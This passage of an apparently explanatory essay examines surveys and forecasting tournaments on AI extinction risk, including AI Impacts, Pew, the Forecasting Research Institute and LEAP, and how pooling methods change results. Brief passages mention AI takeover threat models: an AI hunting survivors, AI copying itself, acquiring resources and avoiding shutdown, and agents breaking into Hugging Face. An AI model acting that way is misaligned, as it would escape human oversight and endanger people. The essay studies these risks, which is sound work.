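The median doubled between 2023 and 2024, but the mean rose much less, from the 16.2% that Kestin and Soares report for 2023 to 18.3%. People mostly answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% once slightly more than half of them answer 10% or more. In 2023, between 37.8% and 51.4% gave such answers, depending on the version of the question. The combined share in 2024 was 51%, near the top of that range, so researchers probably became more worried, but by less than the doubling of the median suggests.

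In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that 68.3% of the AI researchers they surveyed thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Almost half of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of at least 5%, and 59% of the pessimists gave extremely good outcomes at least 5%. Many researchers therefore take both possibilities seriously.

AI researchers also disagree about how fast AI should develop. AI Impacts asked them which global pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic. In 2024, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. The share who wanted a "much slower" pace rose from 5% to 9%. Researchers agreed far more about safety research, which 72% wanted to see increased.

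AI Impacts asked researchers about specific dangers over the next 30 years, and extinction scenarios did not rank highest. Portfolio reports that 83% thought substantial or extreme concern was justified about AI making false information easier to spread, and 77% about large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Between 69% and 72% thought the same about each of three other dangers: authoritarian control of populations, growing inequality, and dangerous groups gaining powerful tools such as engineered viruses. For a powerful AI with badly set goals, the figure was 46%.

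### How much the wording matters

An occupation is a collection of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people (HLMI), they should also be able to do every occupation. Yet in 2024 the researchers gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042 and a 50% chance of automating all occupations by 2098, 56 years later. The gap was larger in every earlier round.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know why people give later dates for automating all occupations than for HLMI, but they offer several possible explanations. Only the HLMI question includes an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the question on all occupations, people estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and thinking through real jobs may make full automation seem harder. They may also think of physical work when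 they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". Or they may estimate when employers will actually replace everyone, although the question is only about when that will be possible.

If respondents are answering different questions, their views may be more consistent than they look. But it would still be wrong to quote 2042 as the date when researchers expect AI to be able to replace everyone. Slate Star Codex concluded from the 2016 round, when the gap was 77 years, that it's hard to argue that AI experts have a strong opinion on the subject.

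The format of the question also affects the answers, even when the event is the same. AI Impacts asks half of its respondents how many years it will take until the chance of HLMI reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. It asks the other half how likely HLMI is within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. In 2023, the first group put the 50% point 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away. AI Impacts gives the two formats equal weight because nobody knows which is more accurate, so its estimate of a 50% chance by 2047 falls between the two groups' answers.

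Researchers seem to have steadier views on narrower questions. AI Impacts asked about 32 specific tasks in both 2022 and 2023, and the expected date moved only one year earlier on average, and moved later for 11 of the tasks. In the same period, the expected date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier and the date for the automation of all occupations moved 48 years earlier. The question of extinction is broad, more like HLMI than like a specific task such as folding laundry, which is a reason not to treat answers about it as precise.

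The wording of the extinction question has had smaller effects so far. In 2023 the medians for the general and 100-year versions were both 5%, and the median for the loss-of-control version was 10%. Grace takes this as a sign that "at least 5%" is robust. The higher loss-of-control median is odd, though, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction or disempowerment. This looks like the conjunction fallacy that YouGov saw in the public's answers.

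A 2023 study by Karger and colleagues, which Grace discusses, found a much larger effect. The researchers gave participants examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked for the probability of extinction in the form "1 in X". These participants' answers were almost a million times lower than those of people asked in the usual way.

Grace replies that somebody who believes the chance is 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1, not 5. As far as she knows, nobody else has observed the effect. She also argues that if thinking about rare events always lowered people's estimates, researchers who have thought a lot about AI's effects should give lower numbers than other researchers, but their numbers are similar or slightly higher.

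These are good arguments against the idea that people type 5% to mean "practically zero". They are weaker against the possibility that many people have no number in mind until the question suggests a scale. Karger's result needs to be replicated with AI researchers before anyone can say how much it matters here.

### What the missing 90% might think

The most common objection to Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) is that worried researchers may have been more willing to answer it. One reader commented that many AI researchers don't seem very concerned about the risks, so they may never have opened the survey, and that they would have given different answers.

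In the 2024 round, about 10% of the invited researchers replied, and about 51% of those put the risk at 10% or more. They make up 0.10 × 51%, or about 5%, of everyone invited. Without any assumption about the 90% who didn't reply, the true share among everyone invited could be anywhere from about 5% (if none of them would have put the risk that high) to about 95% (if all of them would have). Asking more people wouldn't narrow this range unless a larger fraction of them replied.

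Neither extreme is realistic, because each would require thousands of researchers who didn't reply to agree with each other. A more informative question is how strong the bias would have to be to mislead us. Suppose only 25% of all invited researchers really put the risk at 10% or more. For them to make up 51% of respondents, about 20% of them would have had to reply, compared with about 6.5% of everyone else, which would make them about three times as likely to take part.

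AI Impacts gives several reasons to doubt that anything like this happened, mostly with data from 2023.

The invitation, which in 2023 described the topic as "the future of AI progress", didn't mention risk, so most people couldn't have decided whether to take part based on their views about extinction. AI Impacts also offered payment (about $50 a person, according to Grace) and sent many reminders, which should bring in people with no special interest in the subject.

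Few people left once they saw the questions. About 15% of those who looked at the survey answered nothing, and they could see only the first three pages, where extinction came up only on the third. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. Grace calculates that the median would still have been 5% even if the 5% who did not finish were the least worried people and the least worried 5% of the rest had skipped a question on extinction.

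Grace concedes that people involved in AI safety are probably more likely to answer the survey. But only 10.3% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Grace found the same median, 5%, among respondents who had thought about that impact "a little" or "very little".

This last check is the most convincing, because people who can barely remember thinking about the subject are unlikely to have answered the survey in order to warn others about it. But it also gives less reason to treat the result as expert opinion. If people who have hardly considered the question give the same median answer as everyone else, the 5% may have little to do with respondents' knowledge of AI.

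AI Impacts also compared some characteristics of people who replied and people who didn't. Women replied at about 66% of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. They made up only about a tenth of those invited, so this can't have changed the results much. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates replied at 84% of the average rate and gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so their underrepresentation makes the published figures slightly too low. Both differences in response rate are far smaller than a factor of three, but people's opinions may affect their willingness to answer more than their sex or education does.

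There is very little evidence on whether people decline these surveys because of their views on AI. In 2024, AI Impacts let people who declined its survey say why. Only 12 did, and 2 of them gave reasons connected with their views. One did not want the survey to help people who campaign to slow AI down, and the other thought long-term risks get attention at the expense of systemic problems.

Other critics suspect that AI Impacts wants to please its funders, who care about extinction from AI. Grace replies that money for this kind of work has been easy to find and that much of it went to paying respondents in order to reduce bias. It would make little sense to spend $100,000 on making the sample more representative if AI Impacts wanted a skewed one. The questions could still contain unconscious bias, but they are public and have hardly changed since 2016.

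A bias large enough to turn a typical answer of "practically zero" into 5% looks unlikely in the 2023 round. The claim that half of all AI researchers put the risk at 10% or more is much less secure. The 51% comes from the 2024 round, which had a lower response rate, and even a slight bias could mean that the true share is below half.

The sample may also lean the other way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may overrepresent people who are optimistic about the field's potential. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented in the 2024 round, because their employers publish less and less at the venues AI Impacts uses to compile its list. Coxon and Hubinger both worked at such companies, but nobody knows whether more responses from their former colleagues would have raised the numbers.

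*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a lower figure from an earlier survey by a different team. The machine learning researchers who answered it in 2019 gave a median probability of 2% for an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, compared with 5% in the 2016 survey. Both surveys predate ChatGPT, and the difference between them may come from who replied.

None of these surveys covers the events of 2026. The news outlet Cybernews polled researchers in October 2026, but included only 103 of them, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Of these, 30% considered it very plausible that a self-improving AI would be a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% considered it somewhat plausible. Yet 48.5% expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be very or fairly good. Researchers apparently still combine optimism with fear,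 as AI Impacts found in 2023, but the sample is too small to show whether the balance has changed.

### Do better-informed experts worry more?

For the 2025 paper *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found that they fell into two groups. One saw AI as a tool that people can control, and the other saw it as an agent that people may not be able to control.

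Most of the experts (78%) agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the argument that power helps with almost any goal. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such concepts. Field suggests that people who want to explain AI safety should begin by clarifying its terms.

This result doesn't prove that experts would worry if they knew the arguments. Learning about instrumental convergence may make some people worry, but people who already worry are also more likely to read about AI safety and learn its terms, while someone who finds the idea absurd has little reason to. A third factor, such as having friends who work on AI safety, could cause both the worry and the familiarity with the terms. Knowing a term also doesn't make the argument behind it correct. People who believe in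 astrology, for example, usually know more astrological terms than people who don't.

To separate these explanations, someone would have to teach the concepts to a random half of a group of researchers and then compare the two halves. A sample of 111 people is also small, especially for comparing the few at the extremes.

AI Impacts found that researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher probabilities, which fits Field's result only loosely. If knowledge of the arguments were the main reason for concern, one would expect a bigger difference.

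### Why one group says 3% and another says 25%

Portfolio mentions a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. Judging by the survey's size, it is almost certainly the 2025 one by O'Donovan and colleagues that Grace criticises. In February 2026, estimates came from 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in the communities that work on existential risk and AI safety, who were about to attend a summit on existential security. They gave a median probability of 25% and a mean of 34% that humanity would go extinct or be permanently disempowered before 2100.

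The 3% is a share of people and the 25% is a probability, so they can't be directly compared. O'Donovan and colleagues asked an open question about people's main concern. A researcher who puts the risk of extinction at 10% may still answer "misinformation", because it is already happening and extinction may never happen. AI Impacts' respondents were also more worried about false information than about an AI with badly set goals, so the two surveys agree on this point.

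The summit poll's published summary doesn't limit the 25% to AI, so it may include the risk from nuclear war and pandemics, although AI probably accounts for most of it in this group. The figures include only people who agreed to have their answers made public.

The groups would probably disagree even if they were asked identical questions, because people who think there's a serious chance that AI will end humanity are more likely to work on preventing it than people who think the chance is zero. *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, an earlier poll of AI safety and strategy researchers, reported medians of 20% and 30% for two questions about existential risk. This shows that people in the field have held such views for some time, but it isn't independent confirmation that they are right.

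People who worry about AI may be more likely to become AI safety researchers, but that doesn't show that their worries are wrong. People who worry about bridges collapsing may also be more likely to become bridge inspectors, and they end up knowing more about bridges. But nobody can check the track record of AI safety researchers, because no catastrophe of the kind they worry about has happened.

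Selection also affects AI researchers as a group, since people who think a technology is harmful tend not to make a career of building it. O'Donovan and colleagues' survey had a response rate of only 4%. According to Grace, they didn't make clear how they chose whom to invite, reported no attempt to reduce or measure non-response bias, and left out about 20% of the completed surveys. Grace runs a competing survey, so she isn't a neutral judge, but a 4% response rate leaves more room for bias than the 10% in hers.

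Selection is most extreme in collections of interviews. In 2026, the non-profit Palisade Research published video interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at the first two, put the chance of human extinction at roughly even. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade admits that it found interviewees through its own contacts and that members of safety teams are overrepresented. The interviews show what these people think and why, but they can't be used to estimate how many of their colleagues agree.

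Selection doesn't explain all the disagreement. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely advanced AI is to cause extinction or a comparable permanent loss of control before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors at Chalmers, a Swedish university, put the probability between 60% and 80%. Others said the risk was low and the evidence for a catastrophe very weak, and some said far too little is known to make an estimate. A median leaves out anyone who declines to give a number, so it can give the impression that researchers are more willing to quantify the risk than they are.

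### Experts are more optimistic than the public about everyday life

Pew published a comparison of AI experts and the American public in 2025. Portfolio reports that 56% of the experts, but only 17% of US adults, expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. The gap was larger for work. According to PC Gamer's *'AI experts' disagree with the public about whether it's a good thing*, 73% of the experts thought AI would be good for jobs, compared with 23% of adults.

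Pew counted as experts people in the United States whose work or research relates to AI and who had been authors or presenters at an AI conference in 2023 or 2024. People who work with AI know more about what it can do, but they have also chosen to work on it, many of them earn well from it, and their own jobs may be safer than a truck driver's. PC Gamer compares asking them about AI to asking a seller of health tonics whether the tonic works, which is a bit unfair given how much they know about it.

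Pew's experts and AI Impacts' researchers, both drawn largely from conferences, gave compatible answers, even though Pew's experts seem much calmer. Suppose someone thinks there's an 85% chance that AI makes life better, a 5% chance that it changes little and a 10% chance that it leads to extinction or permanent disempowerment. This person could tell Pew that the effect will be positive and still be among the half of AI Impacts' respondents who put the risk at 10% or more. Pew also asked about the next 20 years, while two of the three versions of AI Impacts' question have no deadline.

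Pollsters rarely ask the public for a probability of extinction, so the two groups are harder to compare on that. The median answer in Rethink Priorities' American survey was 15%, three times the 5% that the median researcher gave for the next 100 years in 2023. This is despite the researchers' question also including disempowerment, which should have made their number higher. The typical American may therefore be more pessimistic than the typical researcher about extinction too, although many Americans gave only about 1%.

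## Forecasting tournaments and panels

Researchers who answer the AI Impacts survey give a number and move on to the next question. Forecasters in a tournament also write down their reasons, read other people's, revise their numbers, and are scored once the outcome is known. But most will never be scored on human extinction by 2100, because extinction would leave no one to do the scoring, and otherwise they would probably die before the question was settled.

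### How forecasters earn a score

IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran the tournament that made this method famous. Teams competed to put probabilities on world events, and the Good Judgment Project won. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) reports that the project's best method of combining forecasts was on the right side of 50/50 in 86.2% of daily forecasts. That method beat by 60% the simple average of forecasts from a control group whose members worked alone and without training. The project moved the top 2% of its first-year forecasters into elite teams. "Superforecaster" has since come to mean someone with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on questions about the next year or two.

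Forecasting tournaments usually score people by squared error. If a forecaster gives an event the probability p, the penalty is (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the probability is q and reports p expects a penalty of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). This is smallest when p = q, so forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting the probability they believe.

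Scoring forecasts against outcomes works badly for very small probabilities. If an event doesn't happen, a forecast of 1% receives a penalty of 0.0001 points, and a forecast of 0.001% receives almost none. The scores barely differ even though the forecasts differ by a factor of 1,000, so an excellent record on elections and wars is little evidence that somebody can distinguish a 1-in-100 risk from a 1-in-100,000 one. Ezra Karger, who has run several of the studies below, acknowledges in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains".

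Slow feedback is the other problem. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) proposes to address this with reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters are scored on how well they predict other forecasters' answers. The hope is that the best way to predict what careful people will conclude is to think carefully about the question yourself. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) tested the method on questions with checkable answers. People randomly assigned to reciprocal scoring were as accurate as people scored on actual outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than a control group. A weakness of the method is that if everyone shares a mistake, whoever predicts that mistake best gets the top score.

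### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute used both kinds of scoring in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, 32 of whom specialised in AI, worked on questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The forecasts closed on October 31, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, describes a four-stage process. Participants made their own forecasts and then refined them in teams, which also had to summarise the main arguments on each side. The organisers used reciprocal scoring for forecasts about years after 2030 and gave prizes for good written explanations.

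The median forecasts on AI were:

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10% of humanity dies within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 people left | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters' and fairly close to the 5% that AI Impacts found in the same year.

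Estimates vary much more within each group than between the two groups. Among superforecasters who gave a nonzero answer, the highest estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest. The AI experts' estimates varied less, but even without two outliers they ranged from about 0.1% to near certainty. Saying that superforecasters "believe" the risk is 0.38% is therefore misleading, because some of them would consider that figure far too high.

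Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 (4% compared with 2.13%), but that AI was more likely to cause extinction (0.38% compared with 0.074%). This makes sense if a nuclear war would leave survivors in remote places while a hostile AI could keep looking for them. But some teams argued that killing the millions of people who live very remotely would be extremely difficult and would gain an AI little. Others replied that AI systems might kill people without hunting them down, by using up resources that humans need or fighting each other over those resources.

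Participants also said how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks. Both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters did so even though their median forecast for extinction was well below 1%. They put nuclear weapons first only when they divided $50 billion in the final survey, imagining that nobody was spending anything on the risks yet. Hadshar suggests that they saw AI as the more neglected problem.

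Hadshar's post also reports a result that is less informative than it looks. After the tournament, some participants estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median was 1%. The same people's median for extinction from AI, without that assumption, was 0.225%. For AI experts, the figures were 6% and 2%.

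The later question asked about "human extinction" without saying that AI had to cause it, so the answers don't necessarily show that participants thought the arrival of AGI would make extinction three or four times as likely. During the tournament, the medians for extinction from any cause by 2100 were also 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts. Participants may have repeated their overall figure, in which case the assumption about AGI had little effect on their answers.

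### Why hardly anyone changed their mind

The organisers hoped that months of discussion would bring the two groups closer to agreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few participants changed their minds, although they could earn money by persuading others.

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) think that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, because the events that might prove them wrong were so far away. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else would be. These results fit that explanation, but they would also fit if the most worried participants were right that the danger comes late and that other people underrate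 it.

There are also more mundane explanations. In the discussion below the announcement, one participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics, then often waiting more than a week for teammates' feedback, by which time they had forgotten most of the details. Another said that superforecasters and experts only began talking to each other after months of work, when people were already tired. A commenter pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

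The dropout rate also matters for the experts' 3% estimate, because those who agreed to debate existential risk for months, and then stayed, are probably more interested in the subject than their colleagues. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

In the top fifth of each group by reciprocal score, the median forecast for extinction from AI by 2100 was lower than in the group as a whole, at 0.088% for 16 superforecasters and 0.24% for only five AI experts. But these scores may not settle the dispute, because the superforecasters scored better than the experts only by being better at predicting other superforecasters. Both groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have discussed forecasts with each other for years, so they may know each other's opinions without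 knowing more about AI.

### Eight weeks of argument about AI

The tournament covered so many subjects that participants may never have worked out why they disagreed about AI. In April and May 2023 the institute therefore brought together 11 people sceptical of the risk and 11 concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were all experts, whom the organisers found through the effective altruism community and the project's funder, Open Philanthropy.

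The sceptics and the concerned participants had eight weeks to read, argue online and talk on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

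Even the fall from 25% to 20% is weak evidence of persuasion. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* reports that six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after GPT-4 came out. Those three might have lowered their estimates without talking to any sceptics.

The study counted an outcome as an existential catastrophe only if humanity went extinct, or if its population stayed below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. A future in which billions of people live comfortably but machines make all the decisions would not count. This definition may partly explain the sceptics' low estimates, although the concerned group used the same definition and still estimated 20%.

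#### What they did not disagree about

The two groups understood each other's arguments well enough to summarise them, so misunderstanding was probably not the main reason they disagreed. They also largely agreed about whether powerful AI is coming. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group an 88% chance, that by 2100 AI will outperform humans at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields.

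The two groups disagreed about what would happen next. Asked when AI would replace humans as the main force that determines the future, the concerned group gave a median year of 2045 and the sceptics gave 2450. Many sceptics thought that AI would also need physical abilities, that some tasks would still need people for a long time, and that killing every human would remain difficult. They were also more confident that society would respond to warnings.

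The two groups' forecasts are much closer over a longer period. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that AI will cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very unhappy within the next thousand years. This question covers a wider range of bad outcomes than the one about 2100, so the extra time doesn't explain all of the convergence. But it is hard to call the sceptics complacent when they give a 30% chance of disaster, and one of them wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

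Sceptics based their answers on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the history of other species, since the arrival of humans wiped out large mammals on most continents. A forecaster's track record cannot show which comparison is right.

The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. In the comments on the institute's summary, one reader argued that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen, and the explanation will probably be long, so the difference between the groups may not be one of temperament. Another replied that long arguments about the future usually turn out wrong, whatever the reason for making them. I think both are right. The second point is a good reason to doubt any estimate near 100%, but it gives much less support for an estimate near 0.1%, which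 requires being very sure that the argument is wrong.

#### Which questions would change their minds

The organisers also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's estimates for 2100. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown without human help. The answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical sceptic's estimate and a typical concerned participant's by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

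This follows partly from how probabilities work, though it can sound like stubbornness. A person's estimate today should equal the average of the estimates they may hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. For example, a sceptic might put the risk at 0.12% and the chance of seeing a certain warning sign by 2030 at 20%. Even if the sceptic thinks a catastrophe is impossible without the sign, seeing it can raise the estimate to at most 0.12% ÷ 0.20 = 0.6%. An observation could raise the estimate to 20% only if the sceptic had given it a chance of no more than 0.6%.

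The groups also differed on which questions mattered most. Sceptics gave most weight to lethal technologies or an AI actually trying to seize power, while the concerned participants cared more about progress in alignment research. Economic growth and many of the usual measures of AI capability mattered little to either group. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 are closer to the kind of evidence the sceptics said they would find persuasive, but these forecasts were made three years before the attack.

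### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions had answers. Four of them were about AI benchmarks and competitions: MATH (the competition problems mentioned earlier), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), QuALITY (reading comprehension of long texts) and the International Mathematical Olympiad. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

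| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did so by more. The four results aren't really separate tests, because the same wave of better language models produced them all, and anyone who failed to foresee it would have got all four forecasts wrong.

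Forecasters overestimated progress in some technologies, so they did not underestimate technology in general. They expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost far less by 2024 than it did, and machines to remove much more carbon dioxide from the air than they did. The experts were further off than the superforecasters on both questions, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38.

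The forecasters easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events that didn't happen or things that change slowly. This is a little worrying, because a rule that predicts no change will do well every year until something unprecedented happens, and the argument about AI is over whether something unprecedented will happen.

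The institute then compared participants' accuracy with their views on the risks by 2100 and found no meaningful correlation. The most accurate quarter was not consistently more or less worried than the rest.

We can't tell from the track record whom to believe about extinction. The participants' accuracy scores were close together, which makes it hard to detect a relationship between accuracy and extinction estimates, and only a few of the questions were about AI. The experts' better results on AI are a reason to give more weight to their views on how fast it will improve, but a much weaker reason to trust their extinction estimates. This is because the sceptics and the concerned participants in the 2023 project agreed that powerful AI would arrive but disagreed about whether it would kill people.

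More questions from the tournament will have answers in 2030. For example, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Evidence on longer periods is scarce. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) examined forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but they did not have an advantage on every subject. This supports the experts slightly, though the nuclear forecasters could learn from earlier cases of countries acquiring the weapons.

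### Forecasts for slow and rapid progress

The institute's newest project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), repeatedly surveys the same people. It began in 2025 with 60 superforecasters, 1,400 members of the US public and more than 300 experts, including computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people from AI companies. Its ninth round ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, and asked about catastrophes.

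Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives conditional forecasts, which are probabilities on the assumption that something else happens first. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by then. Experts estimated the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years. Their medians were:

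| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Optimists and pessimists agreed that speed matters because fast progress leaves less time for laws and institutions to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before a larger one killed hundreds of millions of people. In the slow scenario, progress could still speed up after 2030, so the 2% isn't an estimate of the risk if AI stays weak for the whole century.

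Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe on this scale from any cause by 2100, and attributed about two thirds of that risk to AI. Assuming slow progress, the share attributed to AI was roughly 30%. Some forecasters argued that AI is becoming so involved in everything else that it is hard to imagine a catastrophe without it. If AI helps someone design a virus, for example, the result could reasonably be classed as either an AI catastrophe or a pandemic.

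In the 2022 tournament, AI experts gave a 12% chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity by 2100, without assuming rapid progress. LEAP's experts gave a lower chance even when assuming rapid progress. LEAP recruited a broader group, and the 2022 experts had unusually strong ties to effective altruism, so the difference doesn't show that experts have become less worried since ChatGPT.

#### A smaller disaster is more likely than not

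LEAP also asked about a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of this by the end of 2050, the median superforecaster 70%, and the median member of the public 35%.

The high numbers are not surprising, because the threshold for deaths is about 16 million times lower than in the question about a tenth of humanity. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and next most often from military systems. Both experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the event, if it happens, will happen by 2035. For experts, that implies a chance of roughly 62% × 50% = 31% by 2035.

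The public's low estimate is more surprising, since Americans sound more pessimistic than experts in most polls. One likely reason is that they expect less from AI. In LEAP's first three rounds, the public predicted slower progress than experts on 71% of comparable forecasts, and people who don't expect AI to run the power grid have little reason to expect it to cause a blackout. People can also dislike what AI does to jobs and schools without expecting it to kill anyone.

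The survey also covered dangers other than sudden disasters. The median expert gave about a 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040.

#### From two conditional forecasts to one

We can combine the LEAP results into a single chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2100, but only if we assume a chance of rapid progress. Suppose, for illustration, that it is 25% and that progress is otherwise slow. The overall risk is then 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%. With a 50% chance of rapid progress it is 6%, and with a 10% chance it is 2.8%. Two people can therefore agree on how dangerous each scenario is and still report very different overall risks.

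Strictly speaking, medians don't combine this way. Imagine three experts who all give rapid progress a 25% chance:

| Expert | Risk if slow | Risk if rapid | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 10% | 2.5% |
| B | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| C | 10% | 40% | 17.5% |

The median risk is 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, the same as in LEAP. Combining those medians gives 4%, but the median of the three overall risks is 2.5%. The calculation also leaves out any rate of progress between slow and rapid, although LEAP has used a moderate scenario in other questions.

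It would be better to use the panel's own estimate of the chance of rapid progress. An early LEAP report gave this as 23%, but *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that the question had actually asked what percentage of the panel would choose the rapid scenario in 2030 as the best description of the world. Someone who is 90% sure that the rapid scenario will win a close vote might answer 40%. The institute corrected its wording, but because the 23% is a forecast of a vote share, it can't serve as the missing weight.

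### How to combine people who disagree

Even answers to the same question can be combined in several ways. The sceptics started at 0.1% and the concerned group at 25%. The ordinary average of the two is about 12.6%.

Another method is to take the geometric mean of the odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 0.1% becomes 0.001 ÷ 0.999 ≈ 0.0010 and 25% becomes 0.25 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 0.333. Multiplying the two and taking the square root gives odds of about 0.0183, which is a probability of 0.0183 ÷ 1.0183, or about 1.8%.

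The same two opinions give a risk of 12.6% with an ordinary average or 1.8% with a geometric average of the odds, and most readers would not notice which was used. This choice changes the result far more than the eight weeks of discussion did. The final medians of 0.12% and 20% give 10.1% with the ordinary average and 1.7% with the geometric one.

As with Bates's simulations, the ordinary average is right for someone who thinks each group is equally likely to have the correct probability. Unlike the ordinary average, the geometric average has the advantage of giving the same result whether the groups pool their estimates before or after seeing new evidence. If the evidence multiplies each group's odds of a catastrophe by ten, it also multiplies their pooled odds by ten. The geometric average makes most sense if each group has part of the relevant evidence and errs by some multiple, as people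 often do with very small or very large quantities.

But tiny answers can greatly lower the geometric average, as they did in Bates's 1.6%. If the sceptics had said 0.0001% instead of 0.1%, the ordinary average would hardly have changed, while the geometric average would have fallen from 1.8% to about 0.06%. A single answer of zero makes the result zero, and some superforecasters in the 2022 tournament answered zero. It seems wrong to let one person overrule everybody else, especially when forecasters have little practice with tiny probabilities.

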